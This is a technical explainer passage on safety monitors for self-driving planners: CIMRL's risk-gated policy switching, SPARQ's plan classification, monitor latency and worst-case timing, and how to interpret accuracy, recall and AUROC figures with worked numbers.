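CIMRL switches between its task policy and its recovery policy according to $Q_{\text{risk}}$, the expected safety cost. In the notation of Booher and colleagues, a state is in the *safe zone* if at least one available trajectory $a$ satisfies

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\le\epsilon$$

In the safe zone the task policy chooses, and outside it the recovery policy does.

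In an article for Nuro, Booher and colleagues explain the selection with five trajectories. Suppose the task policy gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20, and the last two, including the most probable one, exceed the risk limit. The software removes those two and rescales the other probabilities to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 so that they add up to 1. It then draws one of the remaining trajectories at random according to these probabilities.

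The Nuro version uses several risk values, such as one for collisions with other road users and one for collisions with the road boundary. It rejects a trajectory if any of these values exceeds its limit. If it rejects every trajectory, the recovery policy has to weigh different risks against each other, such as a likely scrape along the kerb against a likely collision with a cyclist. The paper's formulas contain only one risk value, so they don't specify how to do this.

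A hard limit can make the car's behaviour change abruptly. At a limit of 0.20, a trajectory with an estimated risk of 0.19 is fully available and one with 0.21 is forbidden, although the difference may be noise. CIMRL softens the change by lowering the task value as risk rises:

$$Q_{\text{task}\downarrow}=\frac{Q_{\text{task}}}{f(Q_{\text{risk}})},\qquad f(Q_{\text{risk}})=\exp\!\left(k\left\lfloor\frac{Q_{\text{risk}}}{\rho}\right\rfloor\right)$$

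The brackets mean rounding down, so $\rho$ sets the width of each risk band and $k$ sets how much each further band reduces the task value. For example, let $\rho=0.05$ and $k=0.5$. Trajectory A has a task value of 10 and a risk of 0.12, while B has a task value of 8 and a risk of 0.03. Both risks are within the limit of 0.20. A's risk is two bands above the lowest, so its task value drops to $10/e=3.68$. B's risk is in the lowest band, so its task value stays at 8 and B becomes the better choice.

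The rounding makes the value insensitive to small errors within a band, but an error that crosses the edge of a band still changes it, here by a factor of 1.65. The formula also requires positive task values. Dividing a value of −10 by 2.72 gives −3.68, which would make a risky trajectory look better. Anyone who adds penalties to the task reward would have to change the formula.

The recovery policy has another weakness. The paper defines it as the policy with the lowest risk, but trains it to choose trajectories with probabilities proportional to $e^{-Q_{\text{risk}}}$. In Nuro's account, the software then draws a trajectory at random from these probabilities. If only two trajectories are available, with risks of 0.3 and 0.9, a policy that matches this target exactly picks the more dangerous one 35% of the time. Some randomness helps during training, because the critic needs to see the results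 of different choices, but on the road the software should take the trajectory with the lowest risk.

### CIMRL's results in 2024

Booher and colleagues first tested CIMRL on Waymax. They compared it with MTR, the imitation-trained network that generates CIMRL's trajectories, and with SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning method that controls the car directly.

| Method | Collisions | Driving off the road | Average distance from the recorded path |
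|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, most likely trajectory | 41.29% | 14.22% | 29.93 m |
| SAC | 18.03% | 24.73% | 0.58 m |
| CIMRL | 16.76% | 21.65% | 1.62 m |

CIMRL's collision rate was less than half of MTR's, but little more than one percentage point below that of plain reinforcement learning. Without a margin of error, the second difference is weak evidence that a separate risk critic helps. A collision rate of one in six is far too high for a car on the road, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

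CIMRL left the road about 50% more often than MTR. Booher and colleagues attribute CIMRL's off-road driving to MTR's fixed goal points, which turn with the car, so a small error in heading can put them off the road. The goal points can't be the whole explanation, because MTR used the same ones and left the road less often. Perhaps CIMRL avoided some collisions by choosing trajectories that left the road.

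The second test used 30,000 difficult scenes from Nuro's data. Booher and colleagues scaled the results for collisions and getting stuck so that the imitation-trained planner scored 100 on each.

| Method | Collisions | Getting stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained planner | 100 | 100 |
| CIMRL with the imitation planner's trajectories | 82.22 | 54.54 |
| CIMRL with added rule-generated trajectories | 87.64 | 16.98 |

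The scaled figures don't show how many collisions the 18% fall represents. The added trajectories helped the car get moving again but raised collisions by about 7% compared with CIMRL without them. Booher and colleagues write that having more trajectories to choose from makes exploration harder during training. A car that spends less time stuck also has more chances to collide.

Neither test measures how often $Q_{\text{risk}}$ was right. The paper does not report how many dangerous trajectories $Q_{\text{risk}}$ flagged, how many safe ones it rejected, or how often the recovery policy took over. Much of the improvement could come from better choices by the task policy, even if $Q_{\text{risk}}$ were poor. Nuro has also driven CIMRL on public roads, but its article shows only selected clips.

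### Why one plan in four could be unsafe

Even an accurate check can pass many dangerous plans if most of the alternatives are dangerous. Suppose a missed lorry makes 200 of the 256 plans in a batch unsafe. Chakraborty and colleagues report that SPARQ misses 8.5% of unsafe plans and wrongly flags 8.1% of safe ones, judged against the rule program's labels. Applied to this batch, these rates give:

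- Unsafe plans that pass: $200\times0.085=17$
- Safe plans that pass: $56\times0.919\approx51$

About 68 plans pass, and 17 of them are unsafe. If the software picks one of the 68 at random, the chance that it is unsafe is 25%, about three times the rate at which SPARQ misses a single unsafe plan. The result depends heavily on how many plans are unsafe to begin with:

| Unsafe plans in the batch of 256 | Unsafe plans that pass | Safe plans that pass | Unsafe share of those that pass |
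|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 212 | 1% |
| 128 | 11 | 118 | 8% |
| 200 | 17 | 51 | 25% |
| 240 | 20 | 15 | 58% |

Plan repair is therefore least reliable in the scenes where it is most needed. A generator that produces more braking and evasive plans can help as much as a more accurate network, because it changes the mix of plans that the network scores.

The calculation assumes that the average error rates apply to this scene and that an error on one plan is independent of errors on the others. The second assumption is doubtful, because all 256 scores come from the same network and the same description of the scene, and many of the plans are nearly identical. If the errors were instead fully correlated, SPARQ would pass all 200 unsafe plans in 8.5% of such scenes and none in the rest. The average number of unsafe plans that pass would still be 17, but the chance of picking one at random would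 be only about 7% over all scenes and 80% in the scenes where SPARQ failed. The next planning cycle would probably repeat the mistake, whereas the car would have a good chance of catching it if errors were independent.

### Taking the highest score

The software could also take the plan with the highest score instead of a random one that passes. This helps if most errors are unsafe plans that barely pass, because a safe plan that passes easily will have a higher score.

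*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of choice, which it derives for changes to language-model systems. Let $\sigma$ be the spread of the measured scores, $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ the average maximum of $K$ random draws from a standard bell curve. The highest score then overstates the true quality of the chosen option by

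$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

and the option is truly better than the average one by $h^2\sigma\kappa_K$. Suppose the score estimates a plan's clearance in metres, with $\sigma=0.5$ and $h^2=0.75$. For 256 plans, $\kappa_K$ is about 2.8. The chosen plan has about 1.05 m more clearance than the average plan, but its score overstates its clearance by about 0.35 m. With ten plans, the overstatement is only about 0.19 m. A threshold that works for a single plan is therefore too lenient for the best of a large batch.

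The formula assumes that errors are about equally large for every plan. If the network badly overrates one kind of plan, such as a swerve that was rare in training, choosing the highest-scoring plan can be worse than choosing at random. In the example above, a single unsafe plan with a score of 0.99 would be chosen if the best safe plan scored 0.97, and the chance of an unsafe choice would rise from 25% to 100%.

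Training on comparisons within the same scene may reduce such mistakes. *FPD-Drive* (2026) pairs unsafe trajectories with safe ones and adds a penalty unless the unsafe one scores lower by a set margin. It also penalises unsafe trajectories that rank near the top. SPARQ's training data contain good and bad plans for the same scene, but its developers describe no penalty of this kind. Using more comparisons doesn't always lead to safer choices. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, training on all the decisions with both safe and unsafe candidates, instead of a quarter of them, slightly improved the ranking but did not detectably change how often the robot picked a safe candidate.

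Another remedy is to separate the safety check from the choice of trajectory. The planner in *Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving* (2026) first removes trajectories with a high predicted risk of a collision or of leaving the road, then ranks the rest on all its criteria, so a trajectory that fails the safety check can't be chosen for its progress. *RAPiD* (2026) instead trains a critic on a combined driving score and uses it to choose the best of several trajectories, so progress can still outweigh risk, as described earlier.

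A system can also generate alternatives one at a time. In *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), a critic predicts whether each short movement will cause a collision. If it predicts a collision, the planner adds the movement to a list of rejected ones and uses the list to propose another. This can help the planner avoid repeating a mistake, but each attempt takes time and adds another chance that the critic will miss a dangerous movement.

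### Rejection without a good alternative

*AutoAgent0* added the steps of the decision rule one by one to SparseDriveV2, a learned planner, and tested each addition on 200 CARLA routes with unusual hazards and matched ordinary routes.

| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With the verifier, braking after a rejection | 0.095 | 60.0% |
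| With improved detection of objects as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |

Rejecting plans and braking removed almost four fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car often got stuck. The recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle, let it continue but nearly tripled the collision rate compared with braking, because passing an obstacle is more dangerous than waiting behind it.

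When the software chose recovery manoeuvres at random, 73.0% of routes succeeded, slightly fewer than with braking alone. The full system uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to choose a manoeuvre. If the verifier rejects every version of that manoeuvre, the model receives the reason and chooses another. With this feedback, 83.4% of routes succeeded, compared with 77.3% when the model had the same number of attempts but no feedback. The simulator paused while the model was deciding, so the results do not show whether a moving car could recover in time.

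### A correct alarm that loses the vote

*AutoAgent0* also describes a failure in which the monitor detected the danger but its braking plan was not used. The monitor applied Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances, to the planner SparseDriveV2. Its braking plan could replace the planner's trajectory only if it passed the verifier and received a higher driving score. When animals crossed the road, RSS requested braking, but the planner's trajectory scored higher, so the car followed it and braked too late to prevent collisions.

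The scoring formula makes this outcome likely. Suppose the car is travelling at 8 m/s and the scorer predicts no collision for either plan. Continuing at that speed earns full marks for progress and a total of 1.00. Braking at 4 m/s² stops the car after 8 m, which is 40% of the progress that the scorer expects over four seconds. The braking plan's score is

$$\frac{5\times1+5\times0.4+2\times1}{12}=0.75$$

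The RSS response replaces the planner's trajectory only if the scorer also finds a serious fault in that trajectory. If the scorer misses a danger, an RSS alarm has no effect and the car continues with its plan. RSS therefore adds little protection in the cases where the car most needs a second check.

The same condition applied to all six alternative monitors compared with *AutoAgent0*. RSS succeeded on 55.6% of 160 routes and *AutoAgent0* on 83.8%, with one run per route. The voting rule may account for part of this gap, so the comparison does not fairly measure RSS as a monitor that can enforce braking.

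A correct warning can also fail because it is too brief. Another of the six monitors measured how uncertain the planner was about its choice and intervened only after three high readings in a row, so that a single noisy reading would not trigger the brakes. In one test, the warning ended before the third reading, and the car hit a pedestrian. A car could slow gently at the first high reading and brake hard only if the warning persists. If a monitor has clear evidence that a plan would cause a collision, however, the car should exclude that plan from the comparison, however well it scores for progress.

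## How much time the check may take

Scoring a plan and choosing a replacement take time, and the car keeps moving meanwhile. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) it covers 0.7 m during a check of 24 ms, 1.5 m during one of 50 ms and 6.3 m during one of 210 ms. These distances look small beside the 75 m that the car needs to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². They matter because a braking car is still moving fairly fast a few metres before it stops. Suppose an obstacle stands exactly where the car would have stopped without the delay. If the delay lengthens the stopping distance by $d$ metres, the car hits the obstacle at a speed of

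$$v=\sqrt{2\times 6\times d}$$

The impact speed is then 11 km/h with the 24 ms check, 15 km/h with the 50 ms check, and 31 km/h with the 210 ms check. An impact at 31 km/h can kill a pedestrian.

Waiting can also make the necessary reaction harsher. *Real-time safety assessment of trajectories for autonomous driving* (Dinh, Romano and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated drive in which another car cuts in close ahead of the ego. At one moment the ego has to brake at 3.64 m/s² or more to stay within the safety rules. It doesn't brake, and 0.7 seconds later the minimum has risen to 5.08 m/s².

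### From the sensor to the brakes

The check is one of several delays between when a danger appears and when the car reacts. In the example below, the times for the check and the replacement come from SPARQ. The other times are assumptions for a car that takes a sensor frame and makes a plan ten times a second.

| Stage | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next sensor frame | up to 100 ms | 3.0 m |
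| Perception, prediction and planning | 80 ms | 2.4 m |
| Checking the plan | 24 ms | 0.7 m |
| Choosing a replacement | 6 ms | 0.2 m |
| Building up brake force | 150 ms | 4.5 m |
| Total | 360 ms | 10.8 m |

With these numbers, a check twice as fast would save 12 ms out of 360. Starting to build brake pressure while the check is running would save up to 30 ms, as much as removing both the check and the search.

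The table leaves out the time a perception monitor needs to detect a missed road user. SPARQ's 24 ms check starts only after the network receives the monitor's message. If the monitor needs three matching radar returns to report a pedestrian, and the radar measures ten times a second, the wait between the first and third return adds 200 ms, about eight times as long as SPARQ's check.

The sensor data also age while the software runs. In this example, the sensor frame is 110 ms old when the controller receives the verdict based on it. In that time, an oncoming car that also drives at 30 m/s has come 6.6 m closer. Software can compensate by predicting where every road user will be when the verdict takes effect. This works well for a car at constant speed, but not for one that has just started to brake.

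Developers often quote a rate instead of a delay, such as 42 checks a second for SPARQ. The two are equivalent only if the checks run one at a time. A car with several processors could start a 210 ms check every 100 ms and get ten results a second, but each result would still come 210 ms after its plan.

Yu and colleagues compare the speed of their monitors with a planning rate of ten plans a second, or one every 100 ms. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, cite 100 ms as the maximum response time for a self-driving car, against 700 to 1,500 ms for a human driver. They take this limit from a 2020 paper on computing bottlenecks in self-driving software, so it's a useful design target but not a legal or safety requirement. The computing steps in the table take 110 ms and would already exceed the limit.

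### Published timings

The available timings come from very different checks. Dinh and colleagues, at the company IVEX, tested a trajectory checker that applies safety rules to worst-case movements of other road users. Moller and colleagues built a "supervisor" that tests whether a plan is physically drivable, for instance whether a turn is too sharp, and also scores the plan. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe gap to the car ahead. The filter changes a learned controller's acceleration command as little as possible to satisfy its safety limits. FORCE-OPT, from SPARQ's developers, uses a trajectory predictor to compute where other road users are likely to be.

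| System | Time | Hardware | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline of 2023 | 290 ms on average | Desktop computer with a powerful graphics card | One risk estimate with 1,000 sampled futures per scene |
| SPARQ | 24 ms, plus 6 ms for a replacement | Not stated | Classifying about 256 plans |
| Rule-based pipeline that SPARQ imitates | About 50 ms | Not stated | The same task as SPARQ |
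| Reachability checks compared with SPARQ | 10 ms | Not stated | Looking up values computed beforehand |
| FORCE-OPT | 22 ms | Not stated | Computing the likely areas |
| FORCE-OPT, slowest variant | 210 ms | Not stated | The same, with a more cautious backup calculation |
| Cruise-control filter | 2.0 ms on average | CPU, model not stated | Computing and filtering one command |
| IVEX trajectory checker | Under 40 ms | Infineon Aurix TC397B, an automotive microcontroller | One 5-second plan among 30 road users |
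| Supervisor | 1.10 ms on average, 1.20 ms at most | Arm Cortex-R52, an automotive processor | Drivability and cost of one plan |
| Supervisor | 0.17 ms on average, 1.53 ms at most | AMD Ryzen 7840HS, a desktop system | The same |

The table can't be used to rank the checks. The supervisor is fast partly because it ignores other road users. Moller and colleagues plan to add an obstacle check but have not built it. The cruise-control filter considers only one car ahead and one command. The reachability checks are quick because Chakraborty and colleagues did the slow calculation in advance, and its results apply only to the vehicle model and time horizon they chose.

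Some of the timings probably exclude the time needed to run the predictor. The later paper by Chakraborty and colleagues lists 1 ms for the simplest method it compares, which uses the predictor's output without correction. Running the predictor would normally take longer than that, so the 22 ms for FORCE-OPT probably doesn't include it either. If the planner has already run the same predictor, the monitor can reuse its output, but any errors in that output then affect both the planner and the monitor.

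For monitors that use a language model to check whether a trajectory matches its stated reason, Yu and colleagues time the query but not the preparation of the prompt, so the full check takes longer than the measured time. One model ran on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and the others ran on companies' servers. The times for the remote models include network delay and any wait in the provider's queue. A carmaker can't put an upper limit on either delay, and a car in a tunnel may get no response.

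### What SPARQ's speed buys

SPARQ takes about half as long as the rule-based pipeline it imitates. If the pipeline's 50 ms include choosing a replacement, they should be compared with SPARQ's total of 30 ms, which makes SPARQ about 1.7 times as fast. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the speedup mainly to replacing hand-written components with neural ones.

SPARQ saves 26 ms, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 0.8 m. Whether this matters depends on the planner. If the planner has 100 ms for each plan, both versions fit, although the pipeline leaves less time for everything else. At 20 plans a second, the pipeline would use all 50 ms available for each plan, while SPARQ would leave 20 ms. However, SPARQ sometimes gets the class wrong, whereas the rule program reproduces its own score exactly.

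SPARQ is about twelve times as fast as the 2023 pipeline, which took 290 ms. Most of the improvement may come from replacing 1,000 sampled futures with one simple forecast, because the rule-based pipeline already takes only 50 ms. The comparison is rough, since the hardware may differ and the two systems do different work. It still suggests that a learned score would be most useful for imitating a calculation that is too slow for the car, such as one with many sampled futures.

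The car could also use both, with SPARQ scoring the whole batch and the rule program then checking only the chosen replacement. This second check would catch some of the unsafe plans that the network overrates. Even if it took the full 50 ms, the total would be 80 ms, and the car would need the extra time only in cycles where it rejects its first plan.

### Why an average is not enough

A monitor that usually takes 20 ms and occasionally 300 ms has a low average, but it may be slow in a cycle when the planned trajectory is unsafe. Engineers therefore distinguish *hard* real-time systems, which must meet every deadline, from *soft* ones, which may miss a few. They need to know the *worst-case execution time*, the longest that the program can take on a given processor.

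Moller and colleagues timed 800 consecutive checks by the supervisor on both a desktop system and an Arm processor. The desktop system was six times as fast on average, but its slowest check took 1.53 ms, nearly nine times its average. The slowest check on the Arm processor took 1.20 ms, 9% above its average. A desktop operating system can interrupt a program at any moment to run something else. The Arm processor ran Zephyr, a real-time operating system designed to make such interruptions predictable. The Arm processor is the better choice here for a hard deadline, because its worst measured time is shorter.

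A later check may take longer than the measured maximum. Moller and colleagues also ran three series of 10,000 checks on the Arm processor, with only a few outliers. But even if 30,000 checks in a row met their deadline, the true rate of late checks could be as high as 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At ten checks a second, that would mean a late check about every 17 minutes on average. Recorded inputs may also not include the busiest scene the car will encounter.

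For the cruise-control filter, Zhou and colleagues report a 95th-percentile time of about 2.8 ms per step, averaged over 54 simulated drives. This is well within the 100 ms control step. However, one step in twenty takes longer, which is one every two seconds on average, and the percentile puts no upper limit on how long those steps can take.

The slowest variant of FORCE-OPT takes longest when another road user behaves unexpectedly, which is when a delay is most dangerous. It tracks how accurate the predictor has been and switches to a cautious calculation when confidence falls below a threshold. The method with confidence tracking takes 23 ms and the cautious calculation adds 187 ms, for a total of 210 ms. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 6.3 m in that time. If the car needed the cautious calculation in 5% of cycles, the average would be only 32 ms, but the check would still take 210 ms in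 those cycles. Another variant uses a simpler worst-case calculation and takes 79 ms in total ($23+56$), but it raises more false alarms. The car could also run the cautious calculation continuously on a second processor, so that a recent result is always ready.

### How to limit the worst case

Designers can build a check whose running time has a known limit. Dinh and colleagues store their safety rules as a decision tree with a fixed maximum depth, which limits how many branches the program follows for each situation. They claim hard real-time performance on this basis, but they support the claim with measured running times rather than an analysis of the longest possible running time.

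The tree also doesn't limit the number of road users. The checker's time grows in proportion to that number, up to about 40 ms for 30 road users and a five-second plan. At that rate, 75 road users, which a crowded crossing can have, would take the whole 100 ms between two messages in the test. A hard limit on the checker's time therefore requires a cap on how many road users it considers. When there are more, the software should leave out those who can't reach the ego vehicle's path in time, even if they are closer than others.

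Zhou and colleagues use an optimisation solver, which searches for a good answer through repeated iterations and may need more of them in difficult cases. They stop it after 40 iterations. If it hasn't found a valid answer by then, or if no safe command exists, the car brakes at the filter's maximum, which is about 4 m/s² for a 1.5-tonne car. In one test of 90,000 control steps, the solver failed 433 times although a safe command existed, causing an unnecessary braking command about every 21 seconds of simulated driving. Each command lasts a tenth of a second, unless the next control step also fails, and slows the car by about 0.4 m/s. The test consisted of sudden braking and stop-and-go traffic, so the rate may be lower in ordinary driving.

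Neural networks have the advantage of performing the same number of calculations for an empty road as for a full junction, if designers fix the number of road users, map points and plans that go into the network. The remaining variation in running time comes from the hardware and the other programs running on it. A monitor that shares a graphics card with the perception software may have to wait, and perception may have the most to compute when the scene is crowded. An average time measured on an otherwise idle computer doesn't include these delays.

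### From a desktop computer to a car

The supervisor took 6.3 times as long on the Arm processor as on the desktop system. That factor can't be applied to SPARQ's 24 ms, because the supervisor is a small program that runs on a general-purpose processor, while SPARQ is a neural network suited to a graphics card or a similar chip, which some in-car computers have. Chakraborty and colleagues name the card they used to train SPARQ but not the hardware they used to time it. The 24 ms figure is therefore evidence that the method can be fast, but not that it meets a deadline in a car.

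On a safety microcontroller, the IVEX checker checked ten plans among five road users, one after another, in less than 40 ms. At up to 4 ms each, a batch of 256 plans would take up to about a second. At that rate, the chip can check the chosen plan and a few alternatives, but it can't search hundreds of plans in time. A practical design would run the learned scorer on the main computer and a simple final check on the microcontroller.

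When the monitor runs on its own processor, the time allowed for the check must include communication. Dinh and colleagues timed only the check, not the packing, sending and unpacking of messages. Moller and colleagues found that the supervisor's running time stayed stable, but the round-trip time for messages sometimes rose, particularly when the communication software was busy. A separate processor therefore doesn't protect the monitor from communication delays. Engineers have to measure the time from the planner's output to the controller's receipt of the verdict, with all the other software running.

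### How long the car can go without a verdict

ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in the electronics and software of road vehicles, limits the time for handling a fault to the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Engineers work out this interval separately for each hazard, and the car must both detect the fault and reach a safe state within it. A detector can miss a pedestrian while working as designed, so the miss may not count as a fault under ISO 26262. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits, but the same time calculation is useful for them too.

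Suppose the car drives at 30 m/s and a pedestrian becomes visible 100 m ahead. Braking takes 75 m, which leaves 25 m, or 0.83 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes work fully. The chain in the first table takes 0.36 seconds, so the car can lose about four planning cycles and still stop in time. If the pedestrian becomes visible only at 90 m, the car can lose one.

Low speed doesn't always leave more time. At 10 m/s the car needs 8.3 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 12 m ahead, the car must start braking within 0.37 seconds, and the chain uses almost all of that time. A single lost cycle would lead to a collision. The permitted wait should therefore depend on the car's speed and how far it can see. Where it can't see far, the car has to slow down in advance, because no realistic improvement in the check could compensate for the short view.

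### What to do when the verdict is late

The car should never treat a missing verdict as approval. Moller and colleagues build this rule into their supervisor, which regularly tests whether

$$t-t_{\text{recv}}\le T_{\max}$$

Here $t$ is the current time, $t_{\text{recv}}$ is the time the last valid plan arrived, and $T_{\max}$ is the longest permitted gap. If the gap exceeds $T_{\max}$, the supervisor issues a negative verdict, whether the cause is a slow planner, a crash or a broken computer. In a test with recorded plans and artificial gaps, the supervisor detected the violations and logged warnings. Moller and colleagues had not yet connected it to braking or any other response.

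Their condition also does not account for the age of the sensor data behind a plan, because it measures only how recently the plan arrived. If perception lags by half a second but the planner still sends a plan every 100 ms, the condition is met. It is also met if the planner freezes and keeps sending the same drivable plan. Each plan should therefore carry the time of the oldest sensor frame it depends on, and the supervisor should reject the plan if that frame is too old.

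When a verdict is late, the car can continue on the last plan that passed the check, provided that this plan ends in a safe stop. Braking hard immediately would be excessive, because most delays have nothing to do with danger on the road. If the next cycle produces an approved plan, the car switches to it and passengers notice nothing. If no approval arrives within the permitted wait, the car carries out the stop. The stopping manoeuvre must already be stored on the supervisor's side, because the main computer may have failed. The IVEX design includes a library of emergency manoeuvres for when no candidate plan is safe enough, and this library could also be used when no result arrives.

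The old plan is a poor fallback if the perception monitor has just reported a missed pedestrian, because the plan passed its check in a scene without her. In that case the car should start slowing down at once, then brake harder or continue depending on the result of the new check.

A late verdict can still be useful if it's negative. An approval may no longer hold after 200 ms, because someone may have moved into the path, but a rejection is more likely to remain true. It may also apply to the plan the car is still following, since consecutive plans are often nearly the same. The software should therefore discard late approvals but use late rejections as a reason to slow down and check the current plan again. Every verdict also needs to include its plan's number, because otherwise a late approval of one plan could release the next one, which the monitor hasn't checked.

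## How accuracy and recall are computed, and what they imply on the road

A monitor's verdict can be wrong even when it arrives in time. To measure how often this happens, testers run the monitor on plans already labeled safe or unsafe and count how often its verdict matches the label. They usually publish a few percentages instead of the counts. A useful monitor and a useless one can have the same percentages, depending on how many of the plans were unsafe and what the testers counted as one case.

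### Four counts and the measures based on them

Yu and colleagues counted 9 of their 100 Alpamayo trajectories with reliable reasoning as unsafe, because following them would create a hazard. In their best monitor, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 compares the trajectory with its stated reason and with the lanes on the map. It produced these counts:

| | Monitor flags the plan | Monitor passes the plan | Total |
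|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Safe plans | 18 | 73 | 91 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these numbers:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right: $(7+73)/100=0.80$.
- *Recall* is the share of unsafe plans that the monitor flags: $7/9=0.78$. The rest, 0.22, is the *false-negative rate*.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged plans that are unsafe: $7/25=0.28$.
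- The *false-positive rate* is the share of safe plans that the monitor flags: $18/91=0.20$.
- *F1* combines precision and recall: $2\times0.28\times0.78/(0.28+0.78)=0.41$. It stays close to the lower of the two.

A monitor that never flagged anything would miss every unsafe plan, yet its accuracy on these plans would be 0.91, higher than the 0.80 above. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when unsafe plans are rare. The same monitor would have an F1 score of zero, but F1 weights precision and recall equally, and a missed danger is usually much worse than a false alarm.

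All of these measures change with the threshold. The monitor rates how well the trajectory matches the reason from 1 to 5 and flags ratings of 1 and 2. At this setting, it detects mismatches, the task it was built for, with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.81. If it flags only a rating of 1, precision rises to 0.88 but recall falls to 0.27. If it flags everything up to 4, recall is 1.00 and precision 0.34. Yu and colleagues suggest the higher-precision setting for disruptive responses, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and the higher-recall setting for minor ones, such as saving the plan for later review.

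*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe plan gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of plans that are unsafe.

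AUROC has a weakness because it includes thresholds no car would use. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitors for 3D object detection, instead reports the false-positive rate at each required recall. The best monitor's false-positive rate was 24% at 50% recall, 64% at 90% and 76% at 95%. At 99% recall, every version had a false-positive rate above 90%. These figures are more useful to a carmaker than AUROC because a safety requirement would fix the recall first.

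### Monitors compared with human judgement

Labels from people can include dangers that a rule program or simulator leaves out. Yu and colleagues used theirs to compare several monitors:

| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 with lane information | 7 | 18 | 0.28 |
| Opus 5.5 without lane information | 5 | 28 | 0.15 |
| Two-second distance rule | 4 | 33 | 0.11 |
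| Detector of unusual camera images | 3 | 16 | 0.16 |
| People checking whether plan and reason match | 7 | 19 | 0.27 |

The distance rule flags a plan if another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds, which is often true in ordinary traffic. The last row treats the human mismatch labels as if they were a monitor's alarms. Opus 5.5 does about as well as the people, so a better language model would hardly improve the result. The method itself limits the result, because two unsafe trajectories matched their stated reasons and many mismatches were harmless.

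Nine unsafe plans are too few to rank the monitors reliably. If a monitor catches 7 of 9, its true recall could be from about 40% to 97% at 95% confidence. Yu and colleagues therefore added 15 hand-picked unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, and the best monitor caught 7 of them. The added set has no safe trajectories, so it can't be used to measure a false-positive rate.

The human labels are uncertain too. One person labelled most of the 100 plans, and a second independently labelled only 10, agreeing with the first on safety every time. The two could disagree on about a quarter of all plans and still plausibly agree on all 10. If the two missed trajectories were actually safe, the monitor's recall would be 1.00 instead of 0.78.

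### SPARQ's validation results

SPARQ's labels come from a rule program, which can score far more plans than people can. Chakraborty and colleagues report these results on nuPlan recordings from Las Vegas that the network had not trained on:

| Measure | Average over the three classes | Safety-critical class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 0.93 | 0.72 |
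| F1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

They also report an AUROC of 0.9 for all three classes. They call the recordings a testing dataset in the abstract but a validation dataset in the results table. The difference can matter because developers often use validation data to choose a network's settings, which makes the results on that data slightly too good.

The abstract's "accuracy and recall of 90%" appears to be one measurement under two names. An average over classes can give each class equal weight or weight it by the number of plans. Equal weights are impossible here. Even if the other two classes had a perfect precision of 1.00, the average with 0.72 would be only 0.91, and the table gives 0.93. Unless the table contains a mistake, the averages must be weighted by class size. In that case, average recall is always the same as accuracy:

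$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{k_c}{n_c}=\frac{\sum_c k_c}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of plans, $n_c$ the number in class $c$, and $k_c$ the number in class $c$ that the network classifies correctly. The left side is the weighted average of the recalls, and the right side is accuracy.

The paper does not name a class for the false-positive rate of 8.1% and the false-negative rate of 8.5% given earlier. A false-negative rate of 8.5% means a recall of 91.5%, which fits the 0.92 for the safety-critical class but not the average of 0.90. Both rates therefore probably refer to the safety-critical class. If so, the share $\pi$ of test plans that were safety-critical follows from the precision:

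$$\frac{0.92\,\pi}{0.92\,\pi+0.081\,(1-\pi)}=0.72$$

The solution is $\pi\approx0.185$, so a little over 18% of the test plans were safety-critical. For every 1,000 test plans, the counts would be roughly:

| | SPARQ says "safety-critical" | SPARQ says "safe" or "risky" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical plans | 170 | 15 | 185 |
| Other plans | 66 | 749 | 815 |

The 0.92 "accuracy" of SPARQ's safety-critical class is presumably its recall. Accuracy normally means the share of all 1,000 plans that the network classifies correctly, which also happens to be 0.92. But one of the reachability checks in the same comparison has a class "accuracy" of 0.99 and a precision of 0.30, which means more than two false alarms for every correct one. Given the counts above, its true accuracy on these plans would be about 0.57, so the 0.99 must be its recall.

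An accuracy of 0.90 means about 100 errors in 1,000 plans. The table contains 81 of them, so only about 20 are confusions between "safe" and "risky". Two thirds of all errors are plans that SPARQ wrongly classifies as safety-critical. These false alarms are better than missed safety-critical plans, but they are why precision is low.

These counts only partly determine what the car would do. If SPARQ classifies a safety-critical plan as "risky", that counts as a miss, but the car would still look for a safer plan. The share of safety-critical plans that the car actually follows could therefore be below 8.5%. The 8.1% also leaves out the unnecessary replacements that occur when SPARQ classifies a safe plan as "risky". A table of all nine combinations of true and predicted class would give both numbers.

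### When unsafe plans are rare

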